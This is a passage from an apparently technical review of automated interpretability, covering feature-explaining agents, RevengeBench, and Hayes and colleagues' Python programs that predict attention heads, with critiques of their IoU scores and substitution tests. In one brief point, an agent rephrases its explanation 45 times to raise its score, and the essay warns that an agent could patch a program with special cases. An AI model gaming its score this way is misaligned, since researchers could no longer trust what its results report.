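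The researchers withheld all the answers until the last turn to test whether models use each answer to choose the next query. This hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini on circuits and ciphers. In one case, o4-mini studied a circuit built around XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. OR returns 1 if at least one is, so the two differ only when both inputs are 1. Even with immediate answers, most of o4-mini's ten queries switched on a single input, and only one switched on two. It got every test question wrong.

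Newer models have taken a test in which the answer itself has to be a program. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, hid 75 game-playing programs, between 29 and 443 lines long, for five games including poker. The model watches a hidden program play and can write opponents that steer the game into informative positions. It then submits code, which the researchers run in the positions that the hidden program faced in other games. The score gives partial credit, so betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a smaller error than folding. It is

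share of distance closed = 1 − (distance of the best submission / distance of a simple starter program)

If the starter program's average distance is 0.50 and the best submission's is 0.15, the model has closed 70 percent of the distance. The twelve models tested closed between 34 percent (GPT-oss-120b) and 72 percent (GPT-5). These figures are slightly inflated because they take the best of five rounds. Full recovery was rare. GPT-5.5 managed it most often, closing at least 99 percent of the distance on 7 of the 75 programs.

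Writing opponents improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but usually only slightly. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance fell the most, from 0.26 to 0.20. GPT-5's fell from 0.16 to 0.15, and two weaker models barely improved on average. Replacing the raw game records with prose summaries often made the result worse. GPT-5.4-mini's distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, although summaries helped in one game, Halite. So most of the accuracy of a model that writes code can come from good recorded data, and its own experiments help somewhat if it is strong enough to design them.

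### Agents for sparse-autoencoder features

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of experiment to features in language models. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. It can keep several explanations if the feature responds to unrelated things.

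The researchers compared SAGE's explanations with one-shot explanations from Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. They tested 10 features from each of four layers in each of three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a language model from the explanation, that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out text. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71.

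The larger gain is on generative accuracy, which closely resembles SAGE's procedure. Both involve writing sentences from an explanation and checking whether they activate the feature. Generative accuracy is also a form of precision, so it doesn't penalise an explanation for being too narrow.

Still, some of the narrower explanations are clearly better. Neuronpedia described one feature in the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions. SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't". It also found that a feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on programming terms for locks but not on a sentence about the lock on a door.

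In 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reported improvements from a similar loop. Their system, InterpAgent, scores each candidate explanation on seven measures and orders the candidates by their average rank across them. A refined explanation came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These figures are weak evidence that refinement helps, because each one-shot explanation is compared with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80 percent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would give, and GPT-4o mini's one-shot explanation won more often than any single refinement did. Picking the best of five may still be worthwhile, but showing this would require testing the winner on new prompts. The procedure costs 34 times as much as a one-shot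 explanation, though with GPT-4o mini it costs only $0.006 per feature.

The measures can also be unstable. For the feature that responds to informal French, two refined explanations differed by only a few words. Prompts written for one activated the feature more than the controls did (effect size 1.39), while prompts written for the other activated it less than the controls did (−0.72). Much of that difference probably comes from the particular prompts, since the explanations mean almost the same thing. Two programs as similar as these explanations would give nearly identical predictions on a shared set of texts.

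### Where the agent did no better

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from an agent that experiments before it explains, in a 2026 study published on the forum LessWrong. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline, and judged 19 of its first 50 explanations for a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word. The other five were wrong or hard to read. They then built the agent, which could test sentences, look at weak activations, and amplify the feature while the model wrote text.

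Delphi, the agent, and human interpretability researchers each explained the same 27 features. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and ran the evaluations. The third score in the table uses embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
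| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The study's summary gives scores of 84 percent for Delphi, 82 percent for the agent and 58 percent for the experts, but the experts' figure is only their detection score. Their average was 68 percent, still well behind the other two.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may limit the scores more than the explainer does. A sparse autoencoder can split one concept between several features, or leave a general feature inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers. No short explanation would fit such features well. In support of this, the agent's scores correlated with Delphi's across features (0.81). The best available score also averaged 92 percent for features dominated by a single token, but 77 percent for those whose activity was spread most widely. Each group had only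 five features, and the authors call the evidence weak.

The experts' results seem to me to point at the scorer instead.

For one feature, an expert's explanation listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and got a detection score of 59 percent, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. Another expert explanation scored below chance, although it had been accurate in manual tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' careful qualifications confused the model that had to apply them. If so, the low human scores are weak evidence about the features. Code that searches for the three phrases would apply the expert's rule exactly and show whether the two extra phrases improve the predictions or cause false alarms.

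On one feature, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times for a 2 percent improvement, without running another experiment. It rarely amplified features to study their effect on the output, because doing so didn't raise its score. A simple script scored higher than both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one.

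Haklay and colleagues also found little difference between an agent that ran its own experiments and a one-shot system that received a fixed set of experimental results. On six published circuits, the two systems matched the human explanations about equally often, although the agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. The underlying model had already memorized at least one of the circuits, which may have hidden some of the benefit of experimenting.

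### What a runnable answer would require

The simplest change is to ask for a function as the final answer. Some of SAGE's explanations are already close to code. Its account of the "can't" feature, leaving out the occasional activity on neighbouring tokens, could become:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    result = []
    for i, token in enumerate(tokens):
        after_can = i > 0 and tokens[i - 1] == " can"
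        result.append(1 if after_can and token in {"'t", "’t"} else 0)
    return result
```

This function is an illustration, and nobody has tested it against the feature. It returns 0 for "Can't" at the start of a sentence, a choice that the English description leaves open. It returns only 0 or 1, so the agent would also have to estimate the size of the activation.

The agent would then need to run its function during the investigation and see the tokens where the function was most wrong. Models in RevengeBench do much the same, comparing their code with recorded play and revising it over several rounds. This loop should be easier to build for a language model's features, because an agent can feed the model any text directly, whereas a RevengeBench model has to reach a position by playing. InterpAgent already has a Python environment for this. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a full programming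 notebook but chose fixed tools, because their agent already cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature and they expected a notebook to cost more. Cheaper scoring would offset some of that extra cost.

An agent that rephrases a sentence 45 times to get a better score could just as easily add 45 special cases to a program. The usual safeguards against such patching would therefore matter here too: testing on fresh text and limiting the program's length.

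Some answers would still not fit in a short function. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task by giving an agent a concept and having it find the matching feature. The agent can send up to 64 texts per request and then submits a feature number, which researchers can test without the agent having to define the concept. For a concept such as "a dog with a leash", a program would have to call another trained model to recognise the dog and the leash, as MAIA's synthetic neurons do. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that roughly 15 percent of the features they examined were about the next word. A function that predicts the activations of these features from the input would leave out the effect that best explains them.

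## Python programs for attention heads, 2026

In June 2026, Hayes and colleagues released Python programs, written by Claude Sonnet 4, that predict attention maps in four pretrained language models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best available program for each head puts roughly three quarters to four fifths of the attention in the right place, on average. But Claude had nearly always written that program for a different head, and much of the fit may come from one simple pattern.

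The project began with hand-written code. *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, a 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, shows three such programs. In the first, each token attends to the next token. In the second, each token spreads its attention evenly over all later punctuation marks. The third links grammatically related words, but it assumes that every word is a single token, so a word split into several tokens shifts all the links after it. The researchers planned to have a language model write new programs for the heads that the existing ones fitted badly. By 2026, they were asking for a program for every head.

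### From attention maps to a library

The researchers first run the subject model on TinyStories, a collection of simply worded stories, and record each head's attention maps. They chose simple text because it makes a head's behaviour easier to isolate.

They then describe the strongest attention weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which lists pairs of tokens in four bands of strength. Their published example, from a head in GPT-2's first layer, includes a sentence in which Lily says "with a smile" that someone followed her everywhere. In the top band, "everywhere" attends to itself with a weight of 1.000, while in the bottom band "said" attends to "me" with a weight of 0.014. Nearly all the strong weights go from a token to itself, so a good program for this head only has to fill in the diagonal of the attention table.

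Claude has to write a single function that takes a sentence and returns its tokens and an n-by-n table of weights. Each row must add up to 1. For GPT-2, no token may attend to a later one, because the model reads from left to right. The function may use NumPy for arithmetic on tables, and the libraries spaCy and NLTK for grammar. It may also use helper functions that split the sentence into the model's own tokens and match them to spaCy's words, since the model can split one word into several tokens.

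The researchers run the program and compare its tables with the recorded ones. Claude then revises the program once, using a prompt that shows the real and predicted attention for the sentences it predicted best and worst. The researchers add the better version to the library. They then try every program in the library on every head and assign each head the program that scores highest.

The whole library cost about $150, or 9 cents per head, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost at least $0.39 per feature. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates, which is consistent with a draft and a revision for each of the 1,664 heads in the four models. The last step, trying the programs on each head, needs no language model. For TinyLlama's 704 heads, trying 704 programs on each takes about 496,000 comparisons, but each program runs only once per text. With prose explanations, a simulator would have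 to fill in a whole attention map for every explanation and every text.

### A head that works like an if-else statement

A head in Google's model Gemma 7B shows what such a program might look like. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe it as having two modes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to the apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which in Gemma is a marker that opens the text. They compare this to an if-else statement, and one could write it as follows:

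```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        if i > 0 and tokens[i - 1] == "'":
            attention[i, i - 1] = 1
        else:
            attention[i, 0] = 1
    return tokens, attention
```

Row i of the table holds the weights that token i gives to every token, and `tokenize` stands for a helper that splits text the way Gemma does. This code is an illustration based on the published description, and Claude did not write it. The code cannot match the head exactly, because a real head always leaves a little weight on other tokens.

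### IoU for an attention map

Hayes and colleagues score their programs with the graded form of IoU. If a is the real weight in a cell of the table and p is the predicted weight,

IoU = sum of min(a, p) / sum of max(a, p)

where both sums cover all the cells.

Because each row adds up to 1, this score has a simple interpretation. Let d be the average share of a token's attention that the program puts in the wrong place. The smaller values in a row then add up to 1 − d on average. The smaller and larger values together must add up to 2, since the real row and the predicted row each add up to 1, and this leaves 1 + d for the larger values. So

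IoU = (1 − d) / (1 + d), and d = (1 − IoU) / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.70 means that the program misplaces about 18 percent of the attention. IoU is lower than the share of attention the program gets right, which is about 82 percent here.

Suppose a head puts 90 percent of its weight on the first token, and the program always puts all its weight there. The program misplaces 10 percent, so its IoU is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82, even though it doesn't predict where the head's other 10 percent goes, which may be the only part that depends on the text.

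If the apostrophe head follows its rule exactly on a 40-token text with one apostrophe in the middle, a program that always attends to the first token, the opening marker, is wrong for one token and gets an IoU of 39/41, or 0.95. But it misses the head's only interesting behaviour. Barbero and colleagues found that the numbers this head copies from the opening marker are very small, while those it copies from an apostrophe are large. The head therefore changes the model's internal state very little in the 39 cases the program gets right and much more in the one it gets wrong, but IoU weights all 40 cases equally.

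### Two sets of averages

The scores for the three models that read from left to right are below. The averages for the best program in the library differ between the main text and an appendix.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best in library (appendix) | Best in library (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
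| Llama-3B | 672 | not reported | not reported | 0.79 |

The appendix figures are probably correct. Hayes and colleagues report in the main text that choosing from the library raises the averages by 0.15 and 0.39. This matches the appendix, where the averages rise from 0.46 to 0.61 and from 0.28 to 0.67, but it doesn't match the figures of 0.69 and 0.74.

The abstract also changed, from an average IoU above 75 percent in the June version to a median "as high as 70%" in a later version. The three main-text averages have a mean of 75.7 percent when weighted by the number of heads in each model. This suggests that the researchers updated the abstract but left the June averages in the main text.

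That would leave no reliable average for Llama-3B. If no model's median exceeds 0.70, at least half of Llama-3B's heads score 0.70 or less. Even if those heads all scored exactly 0.70, the other half would have to average at least 0.88 for the overall average to be 0.79. This is possible, but the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and contrasts them with the stronger matches in GPT-2.

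The paper is also inconsistent on two smaller details. The abstract gives the number of programs as fewer than 1,000, but the main text gives 1,664, one for each head. The lower number might leave out Llama-3B, since the other three models have 992 heads in total, but Hayes and colleagues don't say so. They also credit the whole library to Claude Sonnet 4 in the main text but name GPT-4o as a second explainer in the appendix. Neither inconsistency changes the scores, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which version is correct.

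Based on the appendix figures, the best programs misplace about 24 percent of the attention in GPT-2 and 20 percent in TinyLlama. The programs that Claude wrote for each head misplace about 37 percent in GPT-2 and 56 percent in TinyLlama. The best match reaches an average IoU of 0.99, but a substantial share of heads stay below 0.60.

### How much a one-line program would score

Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with three trivial rules. One attends to a random token in each row of the attention table, another puts all the attention in one random column, and the third spreads it evenly over the permitted tokens. The best programs do far better than all three in every model.

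These are weak baselines for many heads. On a ten-token sentence, the even spread scores only 0.17 for a head that always attends to the first token. The comparison omits the obvious rule of always attending to the first token.

Language models put a large share of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to some token even when none is relevant. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to a billion parameters using a form of attention without this constraint, and no sink appeared.

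Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the sink in GPT-2 takes up an average of 57 percent of attention on sentences from Wikipedia, and more than 97 percent for some heads. From that average, we can estimate that a program that always attends to the first token would have an average score between 0.40 and 0.57. It would score 0.57 / 1.43 = 0.40 if every head put exactly 57 percent of its attention there, and 0.57 if 57 percent of the heads put all their attention there and the rest put none.

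A one-line program would average between 0.40 and 0.57 on GPT-2, assuming that about as many heads have a sink on TinyStories as on Wikipedia. This seems reasonable, because Gu and colleagues found that the type of text makes very little difference to how many heads have a sink. The programs Claude wrote for individual GPT-2 heads average 0.46, which may be no better than the one-line program. The best programs in the library average 0.61, which would be an improvement of 0.04 to 0.21. Running the one-line program on the same stories would take little work and would show the actual difference.

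The simple rule at least matches how GPT-2 works. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that in layers 4 to 11, later tokens give an average of 56 percent of their attention to the first token. Erasing the first token's identity left this figure unchanged, but giving that token the second token's position code reduced it to 2 percent. A program that uses only position therefore relies on the same information as the model.

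Hayes and colleagues found that GPT-2's later layers were generally easier to fit than its earlier ones. The attention sink also helps explain this difference, since Vig and Belinkov had found that heads in the first layers pay little attention to the first token. Surprisingly, Hayes and colleagues report that "first token" programs were the most common type in early layers. However, they had a language model sort the programs into six types based on the descriptions Claude wrote inside the code. The labels are therefore based on what the programs were meant to do, and a first-token program can be the best available for an early head but still fit it badly.

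### Are larger models easier to explain?

The average score of the best program in the library rises with model size in both the main-text and appendix figures. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a larger model can divide the work among more heads, so each head can have a narrower function that is easier to write as code.

A stronger attention sink would produce the same trend. Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need sinks because repeated attention mixes information between tokens until they become hard to tell apart, and a head that attends to an uninformative first token does no mixing. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and they found this in the Llama 3.1 family. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, nearly 80 percent of attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

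The evidence from other models is less consistent. Gu and colleagues counted the heads that put more than 30 percent of their attention on the first token. The share was 77 percent in GPT-2 XL, 92 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 99 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. But within model families, they saw a clear increase with size only in Pythia. Llama models may have stronger sinks than GPT-2 for reasons other than size, and comparing three models from different families can't show whether size is the cause.

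The size of the library could also affect the best score. Hayes and colleagues describe the library in one place as the programs for all the heads of one model, and in another as a single library for all four models. If each model had its own library, the best program for each head was selected from 144 programs in GPT-2 and 704 in TinyLlama. Adding programs to a library can raise the best score but cannot lower it.

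The programs written for individual heads show the opposite trend, falling from 0.46 in GPT-2 to 0.28 in TinyLlama. If heads in larger models had simpler functions, Claude should describe them more successfully at the first attempt. This comparison is the only direct test of that idea in the reported results, and it doesn't support the idea, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

### Why BERT fits badly

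Most of BERT's heads score low, even with the best program in the library. BERT learned by filling in missing words, so its heads can attend to tokens on both sides. Hayes and colleagues think this makes its attention more complex and harder to express in code.

BERT is a harder target for this score than a model that reads from left to right, because its tokens can attend in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself and the second has only two choices, so any program that respects the order automatically gets some of the table right. In a ten-token sentence, the first row alone is a tenth of the total.

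But some of BERT's heads are simple. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that do the same with the next token. In another head, direct objects attend to their verbs with 87 percent accuracy, not counting attention to BERT's special markers. Claude could express all of these patterns in a few lines with the tools it had.

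BERT also has attention sinks, though they are less uniform than GPT-2's. Clark and colleagues found that early heads often attend to a marker at the start of the text, middle heads to a separator at the end of each passage, and late heads to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separator. They think a head attends to the separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply, much as GPT-2's heads use the first token. A one-line program that always attends to the separator would score about 0.33 on a head that puts half of its attention there, which isn't a good fit.

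Some of the poor fit may therefore be due to the explainer. One of the example programs for BERT contains a diagonal line of attention that the real head doesn't have, which Hayes and colleagues describe as a hallucination. One could find out how much of the poor fit is due to BERT itself by comparing the scores of Claude's programs with those of hand-written programs for the heads that Clark and colleagues identified.

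### Programs written for other heads

The highest-scoring program was written for a different head in 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8 percent) and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9 percent). If each model had its own library and every program in it were equally likely to score highest, we would expect one head in each model to have its own program score highest by chance. In TinyLlama, then, seeing a head's attention gave Claude no visible advantage in writing the best program for it.

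When many heads do nearly the same thing, the program written for one head can lose to a program written for another without being badly wrong. Suppose 100 heads all attend mostly to the first token, and Claude writes a reasonable program for each. One program will have slightly better numbers than the rest and will match all 100 heads best, so the best match for the other 99 heads will be a program that wasn't written for them.

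The average scores are harder to excuse. The programs for TinyLlama's own heads misplace at least 56 percent of the attention, so many of them must be wrong about what the head mainly does. The prompt may be part of the cause, since it shows Claude only the strongest weights from a few sentences. Claude may have written detailed rules to fit those sentences when a simpler rule would have worked better on new text. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex.

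A program that Claude wrote for one head can be a good hypothesis about another if it predicts that head on new text. But its function name and comments describe the original head, so they may mislead readers. The best program for each head may also reveal little about how that head differs from others. In Llama-3B, a small set of programs recurs across nearly all layers. If the same program is the best explanation of 50 heads, it describes what they share, and any differences between them are in its prediction errors. McCann described a similar problem with prose explanations, where one explanation fits many features.

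The program chosen from a library may also have scored best partly by luck. Hayes and colleagues use held-out stories to choose between a draft and its revision, and they report scores on held-out stories, but they do not describe a separate set for choosing from the library. If they chose the best program and reported its score on the same stories, the averages are somewhat too high.

The error is probably small. If all 704 programs fit a head equally well in the long run, and the limited number of test stories typically shifted each measured score by 0.01 in either direction, the highest score would be about 0.03 too high. The actual error should be smaller, because most programs fit much less well than the best one and all are tested on the same stories. It can't explain a rise from 0.28 to 0.67, but it could matter for smaller comparisons, such as the 0.06 difference between GPT-2 and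 TinyLlama. The standard remedy is to choose the program using one half of the stories and report its score on the other half.

### Text unlike TinyStories

The fit scores come entirely from TinyStories, so they would not show whether the programs work on other kinds of text even if selection and testing used separate stories. A head can do nothing of interest on TinyStories but be important on other text.

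*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but becomes active on computer code. Removing it makes the model much worse at predicting code and has very little effect on Wikipedia text. The children's stories in TinyStories are presumably closer to Wikipedia than to code, so a program that always predicts attention to the first token would probably fit this head very well on that dataset, but would miss the head's only known use, which is helping to predict code.

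Other heads have several unrelated behaviours. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its part in measuring the width of a line of text. They looked at a broad range of text and found that the head also joins the pieces of long words and the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". A program could have a separate rule for each behaviour, but the explainer would need examples of all three.

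Even then, the examples may not show where a rule stops applying. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head responded strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in their examples had suggested. A program written from the examples would most likely cover every year up to 1999 and be wrong about the last 13. Few stories for small children mention a year, so neither the missing rule nor the wrong limit would affect the score.

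The rule about the first token also has limits. Gu and colleagues gave models texts made of a single repeated token. The share of heads with a sink fell from 99 percent to zero in the Llama 3 model, but only from 77 to 62 percent in GPT-2 XL. The sink disappears in Llama because the model's internal state is the same for every copy of the token, so nothing distinguishes the first copy from the others. On such a text, a program that always fills the first column would be badly wrong for Llama and often right for GPT-2, even if it had scored equally well for both on ordinary stories.

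## Replacing attention heads with programs

As the apostrophe head shows, a program can predict an attention map well and still miss what matters to the model. For each token j, a head computes a list of numbers called the value, v_j, and its output is a weighted sum of these:

output at token i = sum over j of (attention from i to j) × v_j

A program that misplaces 5 percent of the attention hardly changes this sum if the values involved are small or alike, but may change it a lot if one of them is large. The fit score is the same in both cases, so researchers use a substitution test to tell them apart, running the model with the program in the head's place. The 2023 audit of prose explanations had found neurons whose explanations scored well but predicted the neurons' effects poorly.

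### How the swap works

Hayes and colleagues run the program on the text the model is processing and replace the head's attention map with the program's table of weights. The model still computes the head's values and passes the head's output through the same learned matrix. The test therefore covers which positions a head attends to, but the trained network still determines what the head copies from them.

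The program also reads the original text, whereas a head reads the model's internal state. If replacing heads in the early layers changes that state, the attention of a real head in layer 10 may shift, but a program's table stays the same. This may stop some errors from spreading when many heads are replaced at once.

The researchers rank the heads by how well each head's best program fits, and replace the best-fitted heads first. They test ten levels of replacement, from 5 percent of the heads to all of them. A quarter of the heads is 36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B.

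The first outcome they measure is perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing between ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent, which means the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 14 percent, since 1/1.16 = 0.86. The test text came from TinyStories, the same collection Claude had used to write the programs.

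The second outcome is accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. They cover science questions and everyday physical, social and causal reasoning, so they are much less like the stories. In all four models, accuracy stayed roughly the same until the researchers had replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads.

The evaluation used only 200 questions from each benchmark, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A real drop of five points on a single benchmark could easily go unnoticed. The average across the six benchmarks is more precise, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

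Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads. This claim is too strong even before considering the controls, because the programs replace only the attention map. A head's role also depends on its values, which the programs do not explain.

### Wrong programs and no programs

In one control, the researchers gave each replaced head a random program from one of the five types other than its own. They repeated this three times and averaged the results.

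With a quarter of the heads replaced in this way, TinyLlama and Llama-3B both averaged 37 percent on the six benchmarks, and GPT-2 averaged 40 percent. Random guessing would average about 35 percent, so the two larger models had lost nearly all of their ability to answer the questions. The choice of program for each head therefore matters.

The researchers also checked whether the categories were distinct, requiring the average attention patterns of any two categories to have an IoU below 0.4. The categories failed this check in all three models. Some of the "wrong" programs may therefore have been quite similar to the right ones. This should have made the control less damaging, so it doesn't undermine the finding that well-fitted programs do better, but it means the category names are a poor guide to what the programs do.

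Two other controls are a harder test for the programs because they remove a head's contribution altogether, by setting it to zero or by pruning the head. In TinyLlama, zeroing the first quarter of heads does about as little harm as replacing them with programs, so the model's performance after replacement can't show that the programs captured what those heads do.

The earlier invented example of a head that puts 90 percent of its attention on the first token shows how a wrong program can be so much worse than no program. Suppose that the first token's value is 0.1, and that the other 10 percent goes to a token whose value is 2. (Real values are lists of numbers, but one number is enough here.)

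| Attention map | Head's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own | 0.29 | none |
| Program: all on the first token | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Set to zero | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Wrong program: all on the other token | 2.00 | 1.71 |

The first program fits well, with an IoU of 0.82, but its output is almost the same as zero and misses most of the 0.2 that came from the other token. The wrong program is easy to beat, even by doing nothing, because it adds a large amount of information that the model doesn't normally receive.

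### Attention sinks and idle heads

Many of the easiest heads to fit probably resemble this example, because they have an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a token as a sink only if it also carries little information.

Gu and colleagues found that in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. A head that attends to the first token therefore adds little to the model's internal state.

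In GPT-2, the sink hardly depends on the content of the rest of the text. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced it to a learned constant in the head's queries, which raises the first token's attention score by the same amount for every token that might attend to it. When they set this constant to zero, the first token's average share of attention in layers 4 to 11 fell from 56 to 25 percent.

Pruning studies confirm that models can often do without such heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) removed the heads that attended most to the opening marker and put no programs in their place. Removing 12.5 percent of the heads in Gemma-3-4B lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks only from 64.8 to 64.1 percent.

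The same study shows that modest changes in perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy don't guarantee that a model still works properly. Removing 12.5 percent of the heads from Qwen3-4B lowered its multiple-choice average only slightly, from 64.9 to 64.3 percent. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 15 percent, close to the best result for the programs. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require step-by-step work, fell from 86 to 32 percent. The loss was much smaller in Gemma-3-12B, from 72 to 67 percent.

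Hayes and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that some models answered slightly more questions correctly after a few replacements, and suggest that this may be akin to pruning. They also have a good reason to write programs for heads that a model can do without, since earlier work found that such heads may still contain learned features that predict how the model generalises. But a substitution test can't show whether those programs are right, because almost any replacement with a small output would pass.

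A first-token pattern also doesn't prove that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 models. They zeroed the heads each method picked and counted how many they could remove before accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by more than one percent. They could zero 4.6 percent of heads on average when they chose them by attention to the first token, and reached 12.2 percent with other measures. The best measure for most models was the size of a head's output compared with other heads in its layer.

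### The case for the programs

Programs work better than zeroing once the replaced heads include ones that matter to the model's performance. This is better evidence than the result for the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, because a poor replacement now makes the model perform worse.

The results for Llama-3B give some further support. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only about 8 percent of heads in Llama-3.2-3B, the version that Hayes and colleagues appear to have used. If programs can replace 30 percent of its heads, most of those heads were probably not idle. The comparison is loose, though, because the zeroing study allowed a smaller loss of accuracy than a 200-question test could detect.

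Removing many heads at once can also harm a model even when removing any one of them does little. Sok and colleagues found that removing any single head with a strong sink had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy. But when they removed a quarter of all heads from Llama-3.1-8B, starting with the strongest sinks, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. It would be an achievement if replacing the same heads with programs kept perplexity close to 7.7. The 16 percent increase that Hayes and colleagues report doesn't show whether programs can do this, since it comes from a different model and much simpler text.

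The other piece of evidence is that replacing heads with better-fitting programs raises perplexity less. Across pairs of heads and programs, the rank correlation between fit and the rise in perplexity was stronger than −0.9 in every model. This supports using IoU to decide which heads to replace. But part of the correlation may exist because the heads that are easy to fit also contribute least to the model's performance. Computing the correlation separately for each head, across good and bad programs, would control for this.

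### Why zeroing is too easy to beat

Even where the programs clearly do better than zeroing, the comparison overstates how good they are. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that setting a component to zero deletes the information it carried, but can also give later parts of the model values that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deleting the information shows how much that information mattered.

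To separate the two, they replaced the component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they found by gradient descent. They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing. A program can therefore do much less damage than zeroing just by keeping a head's output near its usual level.

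Constant attention maps can also replace the ones that heads compute from each text. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) averaged each head's attention map over many texts and used that average for every text, in BERT and two related models. Replacing half of the maps made little or no difference, and replacing all of them lowered performance by 8 percent on average.

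The results for RoBERTa, one of the related models, show how different a constant map is from zero. These scores are for replacing every map in its smaller version:

| Task | Original attention | Average maps | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

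An average map contains no rule about the text it is applied to, yet on the first task it recovers most of the performance lost by zeroing. It leaves a larger gap on grammar, so a good program would have more room to improve on it there. However, Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, and the classifier could adapt to the change. Hayes and colleagues don't retrain anything, so average maps might do worse in their setting.

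Programs as Explanations tested a purely positional pattern, which raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000 percent when it replaced only 5 percent of heads. Given that increase, the pattern is very unlikely to have resembled those heads' usual attention maps. A fair control would replace each head's attention map with that head's own average, which neither the wrong-category programs nor zeroing does.

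### A stronger test

A stronger test would leave out the idle heads. Researchers could first measure how much the model's predictions suffer when they remove each head, and keep only the heads whose removal hurts. They would then put programs into those heads and compare the damage with that of a control:

share recovered = 1 − (damage with the program / damage with the control)

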